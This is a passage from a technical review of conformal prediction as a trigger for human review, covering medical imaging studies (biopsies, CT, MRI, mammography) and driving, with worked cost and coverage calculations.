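The same result appears if one plots the five rows as points, with probability on the horizontal axis and cost on the vertical, and draws the lower edge of their convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. This edge bends at the sizes worth using, here one and three, and passes below the point for two. The slope of each segment is the nonconformity score of the labels it adds. Calibration then sets the highest score a label can have and still be included. If that limit were 2, the system would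 decide this scan by itself, although glioma leads meningioma by only 0.48 to 0.41.

As λ grows without limit, SOCOP becomes LAC. At λ = 0, each set contains only the top label if its probability clears a threshold and every label otherwise, which is Chow's rule. A confidence threshold is therefore enough if the only aim is to call in people as rarely as possible at a given coverage. SOCOP is useful when the reviewer should also get a short list of labels.

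Wang and colleagues tested the scores at 95% coverage on ImageNet and on TissueMNIST, which contains microscope images of eight types of kidney cell. They averaged the results over 100 random splits. They chose λ on separate tuning images, at the point where further gains in one goal began to require much larger losses in the other. The ImageNet rows are for one network, ResNet152.

| Data | Score | Average set size | Sets with more than one label |
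|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | RAPS | 3.16 | 60.3% |
| ImageNet | LAC | 2.27 | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | SOCOP | 2.48 | 37.0% |
| ImageNet | λ = 0 | 249 | 24.9% |
| TissueMNIST | RAPS | 2.84 | 84.4% |
| TissueMNIST | LAC | 2.65 | 78.8% |
| TissueMNIST | SOCOP | 2.85 | 63.8% |
| TissueMNIST | λ = 0 | 4.93 | 56.2% |

Compared with LAC, SOCOP cut the share of sets with several labels by about 10 percentage points on ImageNet and 15 on TissueMNIST, while the average set grew by about 0.2 labels. With a stronger ImageNet network, the share fell from 22.4% to 17.5%. Raising λ from 0 to 0.01 shrank the average ImageNet set from 249 labels to 5 and raised the share of sets with several labels by only 3 points. A person would still have to review almost two thirds of the kidney-cell images in TissueMNIST.

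Fewer reviews at the same coverage can mean more automatic errors. At λ = 0, every set sent to a reviewer contains all the labels, so the 5% of sets that miss the true label are all automatic decisions. About 7% of the singletons are therefore wrong on ImageNet and about 11% on TissueMNIST. Under LAC, some of the sets that miss the true label can go to a reviewer. Wang and colleagues compare the scores by coverage, average size and the share of sets with several labels. A hospital would also need the error rate of the added singletons to judge whether having fewer reviews is a gain.

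### How a score can silence the trigger

Tuning a score for small sets can almost eliminate escalation. Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification*, studied OrganAMNIST, a collection of small abdominal CT images showing 11 organs. Their classifier labeled 93.2% of the 17,778 test images correctly. They set α to 10% and chose the RAPS penalty that gave the smallest average set. Only 10 images received sets with two or more labels. Coverage was 93.2%, above the 90% target, but the singleton rule would have left almost every image to the system, including about 1,200 that it got wrong.

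The low coverage target helps explain why set size did not trigger human review. If the top label alone is right more than 90% of the time, sets with one label each already meet a 90% target, so a search for the smallest sets does not need to add a second label. A target above the classifier's accuracy on the calibration images would have required some sets to include more than one label.

Six of the ten sets with several labels contained the right organ. Octadion and colleagues treat this 60% coverage on hard images as the main failure, but ten images are too few to support that reading, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%. The small number of such sets is a more serious problem for a system that relies on set size to call in a person.

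Their repair changes how the RAPS penalty is chosen. It groups the tuning images by set size, measures how far each group's coverage is from 90%, and picks the penalty that minimizes the largest gap. The number of sets with several labels rose from 10 to 1,244, and coverage among them was at least 94%. In every variant they checked, the chosen penalty was zero, which reduces RAPS to the older score, APS. On a second collection, of colon tissue, the number of sets with several labels rose from 8 to 634 out of 7,180, although coverage in one size group stayed at 88%.

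On the CT images, by contrast, LAC produced no set with more than one label but left 18% of the sets empty. This is a real case of a loose α raising the review rate. Coverage was 80.5%, far below the target. Chance can't explain such a gap with thousands of calibration images, so either the test images differed from the calibration images or the implementation had a fault. The approximate error counts implied by Octadion and colleagues' results show that LAC did rather well as a trigger for review, although they conclude that it "fails entirely".

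| Score | Images sent to a person | Wrong automatic decisions |
|---|---|---|
| RAPS tuned for small sets | 10 | 1,200 |
| RAPS after the repair | 1,244 | 690 |
| LAC | 3,200 | 265 |

The three rows are points on an error-reject curve. The repair adds 1,234 reviews and removes about 510 errors, or roughly two errors for every five added reviews. Moving from the repair to LAC adds almost 2,000 more reviews and removes about 425 more errors, or about one for every five. The images are only 28 pixels wide, and Octadion and colleagues warn that some of the uncertainty may come from the low resolution, so the counts may not apply to full-size scans.

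### The break-even cost of a review

Whether one prevented error is worth five reviews depends on what errors and reviews cost. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) compares two systems for a task with two labels. One decides every case with a probability threshold. The other decides only the cases whose prediction set contains one label and sends the rest to a person.

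Let π be the share of cases with the disease, and let r be the review rate. The threshold system has an average cost per case of

(1 − π) × cost of a false alarm × false-alarm rate + π × cost of a miss × miss rate.

The system with reviews has the same two terms, with lower error rates, plus r times the cost of a review. Setting the two totals equal and solving for the review cost gives

break-even review cost = [(1 − π) × cost of a false alarm × drop in false-alarm rate + π × cost of a miss × drop in miss rate] / r.

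Reviews save money if each one costs less than this.

Suppose 2% of patients have the disease, a miss costs 500 and a false alarm costs 10. Sending 20% of cases to a person cuts the false-alarm rate from 8% to 2% and the miss rate from 10% to 3%. Among 1,000 patients, 980 are healthy and 20 are ill. False alarms fall from 78.4 to 19.6, which saves 588. Misses fall from 2 to 0.6, which saves 700. Dividing the total saving of 1,288 by the 200 reviews gives a break-even cost of 6.44 per review.

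This calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right. The effect of mistakes depends on how many of the reviewed patients are ill. Suppose 10 of the 200 are, and the reviewer errs on 5% of both ill and healthy patients. The reviewer then misses 0.5 ill patients on average, at a cost of 250, and raises 9.5 false alarms, at a cost of 95. The saving shrinks from 1,288 to 943, and the break-even cost falls to about 4.70. At a 10% error rate, the break-even cost is about 3, and above 18.7% even free reviews would lose money. The kind of mistake matters more than the overall rate. A reviewer who misses one in five ill patients and raises false alarms for 5% of healthy ones is wrong in less than 6% of the reviewed cases, yet the break-even cost falls below 1.

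If the aim is accuracy instead of money, human review helps only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the escalated cases, as Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*. In their test, a classifier predicted from weather and river flow whether the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon. The classifier was right on 93% of the days that the system escalated, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time would have made the results less accurate. Such a reviewer might still save money by catching costly misses.

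The labels in a prediction set can help identify a reviewer who meets this standard. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a system that sends each case to whichever of several experts has the best record of telling apart the labels in that case's set. A scan with the set {glioma, meningioma} might then go to a different radiologist than one with {pituitary tumour, no tumour}.

Singh and colleagues tested their approach on 15 tabular datasets covering subjects such as loans, card fraud and truck failures. None contains images, and the "mammography" dataset consists of six numbers per case that describe clusters of calcium deposits. With α at 10%, the researchers combined seven kinds of classifier with three ways of adjusting the probabilities and repeated everything ten times, for 3,150 runs in all.

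With one threshold for all cases, the sets contained the true label for only 30.5% of the rare-class cases on average. For truck failures, where 1.7% of the cases were positive, rare-class coverage was 0.8% with one type of classifier. Class-conditional calibration raised the average to 92.2%, but it also roughly tripled the review rate, from 12.5% to 38.3%.

Their evidence on cost is weaker because the figures are inconsistent. With a miss costing 10, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.5, they report an average cost per case of 0.313 for a cost-controlled version of class-conditional sets, against 0.510 for a threshold tuned to the costs. But their summary of all runs gives the cost-controlled version a review rate of 71.9%, at which reviews alone would cost 0.36 per case, more than the reported total. The summary also puts the tuned threshold's cost at 0.340, and the summary's cost figures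 seem to leave out reviews. If so, ordinary class-conditional sets, which cost 0.143 before reviews, would break even with the tuned threshold at about 0.51 per review, so at 0.5 they would save almost nothing. Sets with a single overall threshold cost 0.413 before reviews, so they would cost more than the tuned threshold even if reviews cost nothing.

The river test also gives little reason to expect extra signals of doubt to reduce losses. Yu and colleagues trained a model to estimate the risk of error from several signals, including whether the prediction set held both labels. The model ranked errors slightly better than plain confidence did, but Chow's rule still produced a lower loss. With penalties of 1 for a review, 3 for a false alarm and 100 for a miss, Chow's rule had a loss of 0.416 per day with 31% of days reviewed, compared with 0.567 and 44% for the trained model.

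All these calculations assume that a reviewer is available. If a clinic receives 200 scans an hour and escalates 20% of them, 40 scans an hour need a reviewer. Three radiologists who each read 12 an hour can handle 36, so the queue keeps growing. Singh and colleagues suggest raising α until the workload fits, but this lowers coverage and stops working once empty sets appear. Another option is to rank cases by how much a review is expected to save and work down the list, which Yu and colleagues prove is the best policy when the budget is limited. Set size can't provide this ranking in a task with two labels, because the prediction sets for ambiguous cases are all the same size.

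### Doubt about the label and doubt about the action

A prediction set with several labels means that the image's content is uncertain, but the right action may still be clear. If a car's classifier can't distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist, the set contains both labels, but the car should brake for either. Escalating such a case uses a person's time without changing the action.

In *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction*, Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2024) build sets of related labels. For a photograph of squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the standard method returned nine conditions, a mixture of benign and malignant ones that would need different treatment. Their method, which penalizes sets that span many branches of an expert-made tree of skin diseases, returned five, all malignant. The singleton rule would escalate both sets, although only the first leaves open whether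 to treat the patient for cancer. Which labels a set contains, rather than how many, also matters for the uses clinicians described in interviews cited in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. They used sets to rule out conditions that would make a drug dangerous, and to spot critical conditions that should keep a patient in hospital.

A system can also use the set to choose an action directly. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) recommend the action with the best worst-case result across the labels in the set. They tested this on chest X-rays with four labels and four actions, scoring each combination from 0 to 10. Suppose the set is {pneumonia, COVID-19}. Antibiotics score 10 for pneumonia and 3 for COVID-19, quarantine scores 3 and 10, and further testing scores 7 and 8. Of these three, further testing has the highest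 minimum score, 7 compared with 3 for the others, so the system can order tests without settling the diagnosis. Researchers have also used medical images to test sets that limit harm, and a simulated driving task to test decisions made from sets.

The same experiment shows how harmful a confident mistake can be. Doing nothing scores 10 for a healthy patient and 0 for one with COVID-19. A policy that maximized the expected score did nothing for more than 60% of the COVID-19 patients. Using sets designed for their rule, with α at 2%, Kiyani and colleagues cut that share to below 10%, while the average score fell by less than 5%. The size of the improvement depends on the scores, which they drew up with the help of AI.

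The singleton rule treats "no tumour" and "tumour" alike when either is the only label in a set, though the consequences of a mistake differ greatly. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) instead releases patients without review only if their set contains the negative label alone. Patients with a positive singleton get urgent review, and all others get standard review. The most serious error under this rule is releasing a patient who has the disease.

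With the costs from the earlier example and a perfect reviewer who costs 6 per case, a "no tumour" decision is worth reviewing if its chance of being wrong exceeds 6/500, or 1.2%, while an automatic alarm is worth reviewing only if its chance of being wrong exceeds 6/10, or 60%. Class-conditional calibration can help account for this difference because it allows a different α for each label. Setting α to 1% for "tumour" and 10% for "no tumour" would limit wrongly released patients to 1% of those with a tumour, on average over calibration sets. The hospital would need at least 99 tumour scans for calibration, and more healthy patients would receive both labels and be sent for review.

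## Retrospective tests on medical images

A retrospective test applies the escalation rule to images with known diagnoses. Researchers count the cases the rule would have sent to a person and the errors that would have remained among the rest. No reviewer takes part, so the researchers must also supply the reviewer's answers. Most assume the reviewer is always right, which makes the number of errors avoided an upper limit. A few use the decisions doctors recorded at the time, including any mistakes. Neither method shows how doctors behave when they see only the difficult cases, or when a prediction set appears beside the image.

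### Cancer in prostate biopsies

In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) retrospectively tested the singleton rule on prostate tissue from a screening trial in Stockholm. They trained a classifier on 6,951 biopsies to tell benign tissue from cancer and used another 837 for class-conditional calibration. They then tested the rule on 794 biopsies from men who were not in either set. All of the tissue came from the same laboratory and was imaged on the same scanners.

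Without review, the classifier got 14 of the 794 biopsies wrong. At a coverage target of 99.9%, the rule sent 175 biopsies (22%) to a pathologist because their sets contained both labels. No sets were empty. One error remained among the 619 automatic decisions, a cancer misclassified as benign. If the pathologist never errs, the 175 reviews prevent 13 errors, or about 13.5 reviews per error avoided. Most of the reviewed biopsies were benign, as the rule flagged 28% of the benign biopsies and 14% of the cancers.

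Olsson and colleagues cite an error rate of 2% for pathologists. At that rate, reviewers would make about 3.5 errors on the 175 flagged biopsies, and the total would be 4.5 errors instead of 1. The gain over the classifier alone would disappear if reviewers' error rate reached 7.4%. The 2% figure may be too low for the flagged biopsies, because tissue that is hard for the classifier may also be hard for a pathologist.

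The calibration set is too small for the 99.9% target. Under the split conformal formula, a miscoverage level of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration cases of each class, and otherwise every set contains both labels. Olsson and colleagues had 471 benign and 366 cancerous biopsies. They apparently still got singletons because they measured a label's fit by the share of calibration cases that fit worse. That share is zero when a label fits worse than every calibration case of its class, and the label is then excluded. This rule is reasonable, but for cancers it guarantees coverage of only 366/367, or about 99.7%. By the singleton error formula, up to about 0.35% of the automatic decisions could then be wrong, roughly twice the observed 0.16%.

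Even the weaker bound is low enough to be useful, so Mehrtens and colleagues' objection to accepting singletons matters little for these biopsies. Their other point, that a confidence threshold would do the same job, still applies. With two labels and class-conditional calibration, the rule amounts to two thresholds on the probability of cancer. The system calls tissue benign below the lower threshold and cancerous above the upper one. The test shows that escalation worked, but not that prediction sets worked better than a well-chosen pair of thresholds.

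### Cancer grades

Grading is a harder task. Pathologists sort prostate cancers into five grades of severity. The classifier disagreed with the reference grade on 117 of the 354 cancers (33%). Olsson and colleagues set the coverage target at 67% because an expert panel had earlier defined consensus as agreement by two thirds of its members. They also tried 80%, and a mixed target of 85% for the lowest grade and 67% for the others.

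| Coverage target | Correct singletons | Several grades, including the right one | Empty sets | Other sets without the right grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 174 | 72 | 10 | 98 |
| 80% | 132 | 153 | 7 | 62 |
| Mixed | 168 | 110 | 6 | 70 |

Some of the sets in the last column may hold several grades, and those would also go to a pathologist. If every set in that column holds only one grade, 36% of the automatic grades are wrong at the 67% target and 32% at the 80% target, compared with 33% for the classifier alone. Raising the target from 67% to 80% nearly doubled the number of reviews, from 82 to 160, but the grades the system assigned by itself may have been hardly more accurate than with no review.

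The 67% target increased errors on cancers of the lowest grade. The classifier alone was wrong on 15% of these cancers, but 28% of their prediction sets contained only wrong grades. Class-conditional calibration at 67% allows the sets to omit the correct grade in a third of the cases in every grade, so it drops correct labels even from a grade that the classifier already handles well. With the 85% target for the lowest grade, the share of sets containing only wrong grades fell to 12%.

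Experts disagree about grading, so it is hard to defend the assumption that the reviewer is always right. On 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had graded independently, the prediction sets contained 65% of the individual votes at the 67% target and 83% at the 80% target. On average, then, the sets allowed for about as much uncertainty as the panel showed. For set size to work as a trigger, the biopsies that divided the panel most must also have the largest sets, which these averages don't establish. If a biopsy is sent to a single pathologist, the grade may also depend on which one reviews it.

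### New scanners and unusual tissue

Olsson and colleagues then trained the classifier on slides from one brand of scanner and tested it on 449 slides that they had scanned on both that brand and another. Coverage held on the brand used in training, but on the other brand the sets missed the right label more often than the specified rate at every miscoverage level. Coverage also failed on 330 slides from another hospital in Stockholm and on 1,220 from a hospital in Stavanger, Norway.

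A statistical test that compares new predictions with those on the calibration set could detect these failures. It needed 49 biopsies to detect the new scanner, 10 for the second Stockholm hospital and 12 for Stavanger. The test is separate from set size and shows only that a batch differs from the calibration data. It doesn't identify the biopsies that the system got wrong, and a wrong singleton from a new scanner looks like any other singleton.

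Set size itself worked better as a trigger for review on unusual tissue. Olsson and colleagues collected 179 biopsies with rare cancers or with benign tissue that resembles cancer. The classifier alone was wrong on 44. At the 99.9% target, the rule flagged 143 biopsies (80%) and left 3 errors. Each error avoided took about 3.5 reviews, far fewer than on ordinary tissue.

The system still decided 36 biopsies alone and got three of them wrong (8%), compared with 0.16% on ordinary tissue. It decided only two of the benign look-alikes alone and called both cancer. These came from Cowper's glands, small glands near the prostate. No prediction set was empty, although Olsson and colleagues describe an empty set as the typical sign of an example very different from the training data. At such a strict target, unusual tissue produces a set with both labels, if it triggers a review at all.

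### Spine scans with large prediction sets

A set with several labels may mean that the disease is borderline or that something is wrong with the image. In *Improving Trustworthiness of AI Disease Severity Rating in Medical Imaging*, Lu, Angelopoulos and Pomerantz (2022) looked for image problems in MRI scans of the lower back. Their model grades spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the canals that hold the spinal cord and nerves, as none, mild, moderate or severe. It checks three places at each of six levels of the spine, giving up to 18 grades per patient.

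Severity grades have an order, so a set such as {none, severe} would make little sense. Lu and colleagues start with the most probable grade and add neighbouring grades, the more probable neighbour first, until the total probability reaches the calibrated threshold. In their test on 409 exams with 6,093 grades, the average set at 90% coverage held 1.28 grades. LAC, which ignores the order, gave almost the same sets, since an accurate model with four grades rarely splits its probability between the two ends of the scale.

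Even with an average set size of 1.28, almost every exam could go to a radiologist if a single set with multiple grades were enough to escalate it, because an exam has about 15 grades. The average implies that between 9% and 28% of sets hold more than one grade. If the sets within an exam were independent, between 77% and 99% of exams would contain at least one such set. Doubtful grades probably cluster in the same patients, so the real share may be lower, but a rule for single images doesn't carry over to an exam with many findings.

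Lu and colleagues instead averaged the set sizes within each exam and picked the 70 exams with the highest averages. A neuroradiologist with more than 20 years of experience decided what counted as a significant anomaly. Seventeen of the 70 exams had one: 11 had distortion from metal implants, four had blur from movement, one showed a large tumour in the spinal canal, and one showed a severe congenital condition. A random sample of 70 exams had five anomalies, all from metal implants.

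Large sets therefore did flag some scans with anomalies that could make grading difficult, but 53 of the 70 exams had no such anomaly. Borderline disease may explain many of those, because mild and moderate stenosis had larger sets than the two extremes. They also had lower coverage. Coverage was 83% at the second-lowest disc, where stenosis was worst on average, and almost 99% at the top level, where nearly everyone was healthy. The reference grades came from a keyword search of radiology reports, so some of the misses may be labeling errors. Lu and colleagues didn't count how many wrong grades a review of the 70 exams would have corrected, so their result doesn't show how many reviews it takes to avoid one error.

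### Guarantees for high-risk and low-risk groups

In the prostate test, coverage limited the errors among automatic decisions only indirectly. Conformal triage, which researchers tested in 2024 on head CT scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, limits these errors directly, without building prediction sets. A model estimates the probability that a scan shows a major abnormality, such as bleeding or a tumour. The system puts scans above an upper cutoff in a high-risk group and scans below a lower cutoff in a low-risk group, and it abstains on the rest.

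The guarantee covers the positive predictive value, which is the share of the high-risk group that has an abnormality, and the negative predictive value, which is the share of the low-risk group that has none. The method sets the two cutoffs by running the threshold test of Angelopoulos and Bates twice, once to limit the share of normal scans among those above the upper cutoff and once to limit the share of abnormal scans among those below the lower one. If the calibration scans are representative, both predictive values reach their targets with high probability.

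In the main test, the targets were a positive predictive value of 90% and a negative predictive value of 95%. A single cutoff with no abstention, set to reach the 95% negative predictive value, would have given a positive predictive value of 55%. Conformal triage cut the false positives from 233 to 8 and abstained on 14% of the scans.

False positives fell partly because fewer patients were flagged as high-risk. The 233 false positives made up 45% of the original high-risk group and the 8 made up 5% of the new one, so the group shrank from about 520 patients to about 160. The number of patients in it who had an abnormality also fell, from about 285 to about 150. Abnormal scans that moved to the uncertain group would still reach a radiologist, but they would no longer be at the front of the queue.

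The guarantee also depends on the quality of the calibration labels. The researchers extracted these from radiology reports with a text search, and a neuroradiologist then checked the results. The negative predictive value fell below its target on 827 scans that a senior neuroradiologist had carefully labelled. The reports had probably missed some abnormalities, which made the low-risk group look safer during calibration than it was.

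### Lung nodules and the length of the list

When a model has to find objects rather than choose a label, the prediction set is a list of places to check. In *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024) used a model that searches chest CT scans for nodules, small growths that may be lung cancer. The model covers the scan with boxes and gives each a confidence score. The prediction set contains every box whose score passes a cutoff, so its size is the number of possible nodules a radiologist has to check.

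Ordinary coverage would count a scan as a miss if the list left out even one of its nodules. Hulsman and colleagues used conformal risk control, which limits the average share of nodules missed per scan. It picks the highest cutoff for which

(n × average share missed in the calibration scans + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration scans. With 49 calibration scans and α = 10%, the average share missed in calibration can be at most 8.2%. The expected share missed in a new scan is then at most 10%, provided that the new scan is exchangeable with the calibration scans.

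The length of the list depended strongly on which growths counted as nodules. Four radiologists had marked the scans. Of the 2,669 growths that at least one of them marked as nodules of 3 millimetres or more, all four agreed on only 928. Hulsman and colleagues ran the method with four definitions of a true nodule and averaged the results over 10,000 random splits.

| Radiologists who must have marked the nodule | Share of nodules found per scan | Candidates per scan | False candidates per scan |
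|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 90.74% | 120.41 | 118.35 |
| At least two | 90.65% | 15.97 | 14.24 |
| At least three | 91.35% | 4.03 | 2.25 |
| All four | 91.43% | 4.15 | 2.75 |

The guarantee held under every definition, but a list of 120 places is too long to be useful to a radiologist. The model was trained on nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, so it gave low scores to many that only one had marked. An uncalibrated cutoff of 0.5 kept the list short under the loosest definition but found only 71% of the nodules.

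The number of candidates is a better measure of the radiologist's workload than of uncertainty. A scan with six obvious nodules has a long list but little uncertainty, and a single faint candidate can be much more uncertain. The singleton rule therefore makes no sense here, and a system might finish a scan without a radiologist only if the list is empty. We can't tell from Hulsman and colleagues' test whether that would be safe, because every scan in it contained at least one nodule, and the scans to automate in a screening programme would be the healthy ones.

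### Severe errors in the choice of action

A system can choose a harmful action even when its prediction set contains the right diagnosis. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, count these errors separately. Like Kiyani and colleagues, they worked with chest X-rays, four labels (normal, viral pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity) and four actions (no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further testing). They treat taking no action on a patient with any of the three abnormal labels as a severe error.

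Their method considers every possible set of labels for an image and finds the action with the lowest worst-case cost for each one. It then picks the set that minimizes

worst-case cost − β × probability that the set covers + γ × probability of a severe label, with the last term added only if the action would be harmful in a severe case.

A larger β favours sets that are more likely to contain the truth, and a larger γ discourages harmful actions when severe disease is likely. With γ = 0, the method reduces to an earlier one that has no separate penalty for severe errors.

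Across ten random splits of the calibration data, the new method reduced the rate of severe errors to 0.54%, from 4.68% with the earlier method. The average modelled loss rose from 0.391 to 1.181, on a scale that assigns a loss of 10 to ignoring COVID-19 and 6 to ordering tests for a healthy patient. Choosing the same safe action for every patient would eliminate severe errors but raise the loss to 2.935, so the new method is a useful compromise on this task.

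The prediction-set policy did worse on the other two tasks. On photographs of eight kinds of skin lesion, it reduced severe errors from 1.84% to 0.66%, with a loss of 1.530. Taking the same safe action for every patient led to no severe errors and a loss of 1.249. On photographs of diabetic eye disease, neither policy led to severe errors, but the safe action again had the lower loss, at 1.415 compared with 1.705. In both cases, a clinic with these loss values would do better without the prediction sets.

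The sets were also too large to serve as a trigger. On average, they held 1.73 of the four labels for the chest X-rays, 6.17 of the eight for the skin lesions and 4.35 of the five for the eye disease. These averages imply that at least 74% of the skin images and 84% of the eye images had sets with more than one label, so the singleton rule would have sent most of these patients to a doctor. Li and Yu use the sets mainly to choose actions, and they do not penalize large sets.

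### The number of severe cases needed for certification

Li and Yu certify a policy only if its coverage passes a statistical test and the upper confidence limit on its severe-error rate is within a chosen budget. Even with no errors at all, the number of severe cases must be at least

ln(η) / ln(1 − budget),

where η is the risk of a false pass that each single test may take. For the chest X-rays, they compared 2,394 candidate policies with five tests each. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each test could take a risk of only about 0.0004%.

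| Images | Severe cases available | Needed for a 1% budget | Needed for a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 366 | 1,233 | 242 |
| Skin lesions | 344 | 1,015 | 199 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 65 | 918 | 180 |

None of the tasks could be certified at a 1% budget. The chest X-ray and skin lesion tasks passed at 5%. On the chest X-rays, the selected policy made two severe errors in 366 calibration cases, about 0.5%, but the upper limit was 4.69%. Comparing fewer policies helps only a little, since certifying even a single candidate at 1% would require 459 severe cases.

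The requirement is hardest to meet for rare diseases. The skin data had 42 calibration cases of squamous cell carcinoma, and the system made no severe errors on them. The upper limit was still 21.6%, so Li and Yu did not certify the policy for this cancer even at 5%, although it passed for severe skin disease overall.

They also added a fifth action to the chest X-ray task, referral to a person. They assumed that a referral never harms the patient and gave it a fixed penalty. The policy had no separate limit on referrals, so a penalty as low as 0.3 led it to refer every patient. The share of patients referred fell to 74% at a penalty of 0.4 and 56% at 0.5, and stayed between 22% and 30% from 0.6 to 1.0.

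With a more realistic referral penalty of 0.7, the policy referred 22% of patients to a doctor, with a severe-error rate of 0.36% and a loss of 0.284. On the same data split, the earlier method without referral had a severe-error rate of 4.51% and a loss of 0.394. Referral thus improved both measures, which the penalty on harmful actions alone had not done. The improvement depends on the assumption that the doctor makes no harmful mistakes.

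### Mammograms that AI reads only when confident

Breast screening offers much larger archives, with records of what radiologists decided. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022), Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues used these records in place of a perfect reviewer. Their system cleared exams with a very low cancer score, raised an alarm for those with a very high one, and left the rest to the radiologist's original decision. On exams from two German screening sites that had not supplied training data, the combination found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than a single radiologist. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, rose by 1.0 point. The system correctly cleared 63% of exams without referring them to a radiologist. When it had to decide every exam itself, it was less accurate than the average radiologist.

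This replay includes the mistakes of real reviewers, but it assumes that they would have made the same decisions if they had seen only the referred exams. It also includes only cancers that screening had found, so it can't show whether the system would have caught or cleared a tumour that both radiologists had overlooked. Vara, the company that funded the study and employed several of its authors, took part in the analysis.

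A 2025 Dutch study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues used an explicit measure of uncertainty. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes 41,469 exams, with 332 cancers found at screening and 34 found between screening rounds. The researchers chose two thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half. If the uncertainty was above its threshold, two radiologists read the exam. Otherwise, the decision to recall the woman for further tests depended only on the cancer score.

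The AI decided 38% of the exams. Together, the AI and radiologists recalled about 24 women per 1,000 and found 6.6 cancers per 1,000, almost the same as when two radiologists read every exam. The combination would have missed one of the cancers that radiologists had found. The AI separated cancers from healthy exams much better when it was certain, with an area under the curve of 0.96, compared with 0.87 for the other exams (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing).

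The uncertainty measure was the entropy of the average cancer probability p for the most suspicious region of the image. For two outcomes, entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.47 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0 when p is 0 or 1. With two labels, an entropy threshold therefore accepts the same cases as Chow's rule, and so does the singleton rule with the LAC score. If the Dutch researchers had built prediction sets from the same probability, some miscoverage level would have divided the exams into the same two groups, apart from ties.

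The difference is how the threshold is chosen. Verboom and colleagues looked for the threshold that sent the fewest exams to radiologists while finding at least as many cancers as double reading and recalling no more women. An overall coverage target controls neither the detection rate nor the recall rate. Because fewer than 1% of these exams show cancer, a system could reach 99% coverage while missing every cancer. Class-conditional calibration would rule that out but wouldn't control the number of recalls. Entropy also ranks the exams from most to least doubtful, which set size can't do with only two labels.

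The benefit of measuring uncertainty is harder to isolate. According to *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, an article about the same study, a system that ignored uncertainty and sent radiologists only the exams with the highest cancer scores would have had to send 91.1% of exams to match double reading. The entropy version sent 61.9%. Part of this gap may arise because the entropy version could recall women by itself, so cancers it found could make up for ones it missed, while the other system could only clear exams and had no way to offset the cancers it cleared.

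About 19% of the recalls would have come from the AI alone. Verboom suggests that women may find the system more acceptable if radiologists also check these recalls. That would add little work, since 19% of about 24 recalls per 1,000 is between four and five exams per 1,000. The 38% saving is in the number of exams. The researchers didn't measure reading time, and the remaining exams may take longer. Younger women with dense breasts would get an uncertain score more often. All the exams came from one screening unit with one manufacturer's machines.

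*TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter approach, with no automatic recalls. The system dismisses an exam as cancer-free only if every image scores below one threshold. In terms of prediction sets, it acts only on the set {no cancer} and sends all other exams to a radiologist, including those with the single label "cancer". During training, the method repeatedly recalculates the threshold and penalizes cancers that come close to the dismissal region.

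When radiologists still had to see at least 98% of the cancers, the system dismissed 19.7% of exams in a Canadian dataset and 14.3% in a dataset from the United States and Australia. After training on the second dataset, it dismissed 13.0% of the Canadian exams. With ordinary training, it dismissed 7.0% of exams in the second dataset and failed to meet the requirement on the Canadian one. These shares are far below the 38% in the Dutch study, but the two systems had to meet different safety requirements on different data, so the gap doesn't show that entropy is a better signal.

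Shafie and colleagues also compute a 99% upper confidence limit on the share of cancers among the dismissed exams. The Canadian data contained 149 cancers in 5,997 exams, so the 98% requirement allows at most two dismissed cancers. With two cancers among about 1,180 dismissed exams, the upper limit would be about 0.7%. This is well below the 2.5% of exams with cancer in that dataset, but close to the 0.9% in the whole Dutch archive. A programme where cancer is that rare would need many more dismissed exams with known outcomes to obtain a useful limit.

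## Tests on recorded and simulated driving

Driving leaves less time for human review than medical imaging does, since a car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres every second. Its cameras record many frames a second, each frame may show dozens of objects, and the driving system needs a label, a position and a distance for every object. Researchers have tested prediction sets for these tasks on recorded images and in simulators. Most of the tests measure either coverage or how the car itself responds to uncertainty.

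### Many objects and many frames

Suppose 2% of objects lack a singleton, and the system calls in a person whenever a frame contains at least one such object. If a frame shows 20 objects and they are independent of each other, the probability of escalation is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%.

At ten frames a second, and with independent frames too, the system would call for help within the first second 98% of the time.

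Objects in the same frame aren't independent, because fog or glare affects many of them at once. The average number of doubtful objects stays at 0.4 per frame, but their grouping changes how many frames trigger escalation. The share ranges from 2% of frames, if all 20 objects always become doubtful together, to 40%, if no two are ever doubtful in the same frame. Shared causes such as bad weather therefore push the rate below the 33% expected for independent objects.

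Successive frames are even more alike, since a cyclist who is hard to classify now will probably still be hard to classify a tenth of a second later. A minute of driving has 600 frames, about 200 of which would trigger escalation at the 33% rate. These would form about 133 separate alarms if the frames were independent, but only about seven if each alarm lasted three seconds. Seven calls a minute is still far too many for a safety driver or a remote operator. Reducing this to one three-second alarm an hour, caused by a single object, would require all but about 0.004% of that hour's 720,000 object views to have singleton prediction sets.

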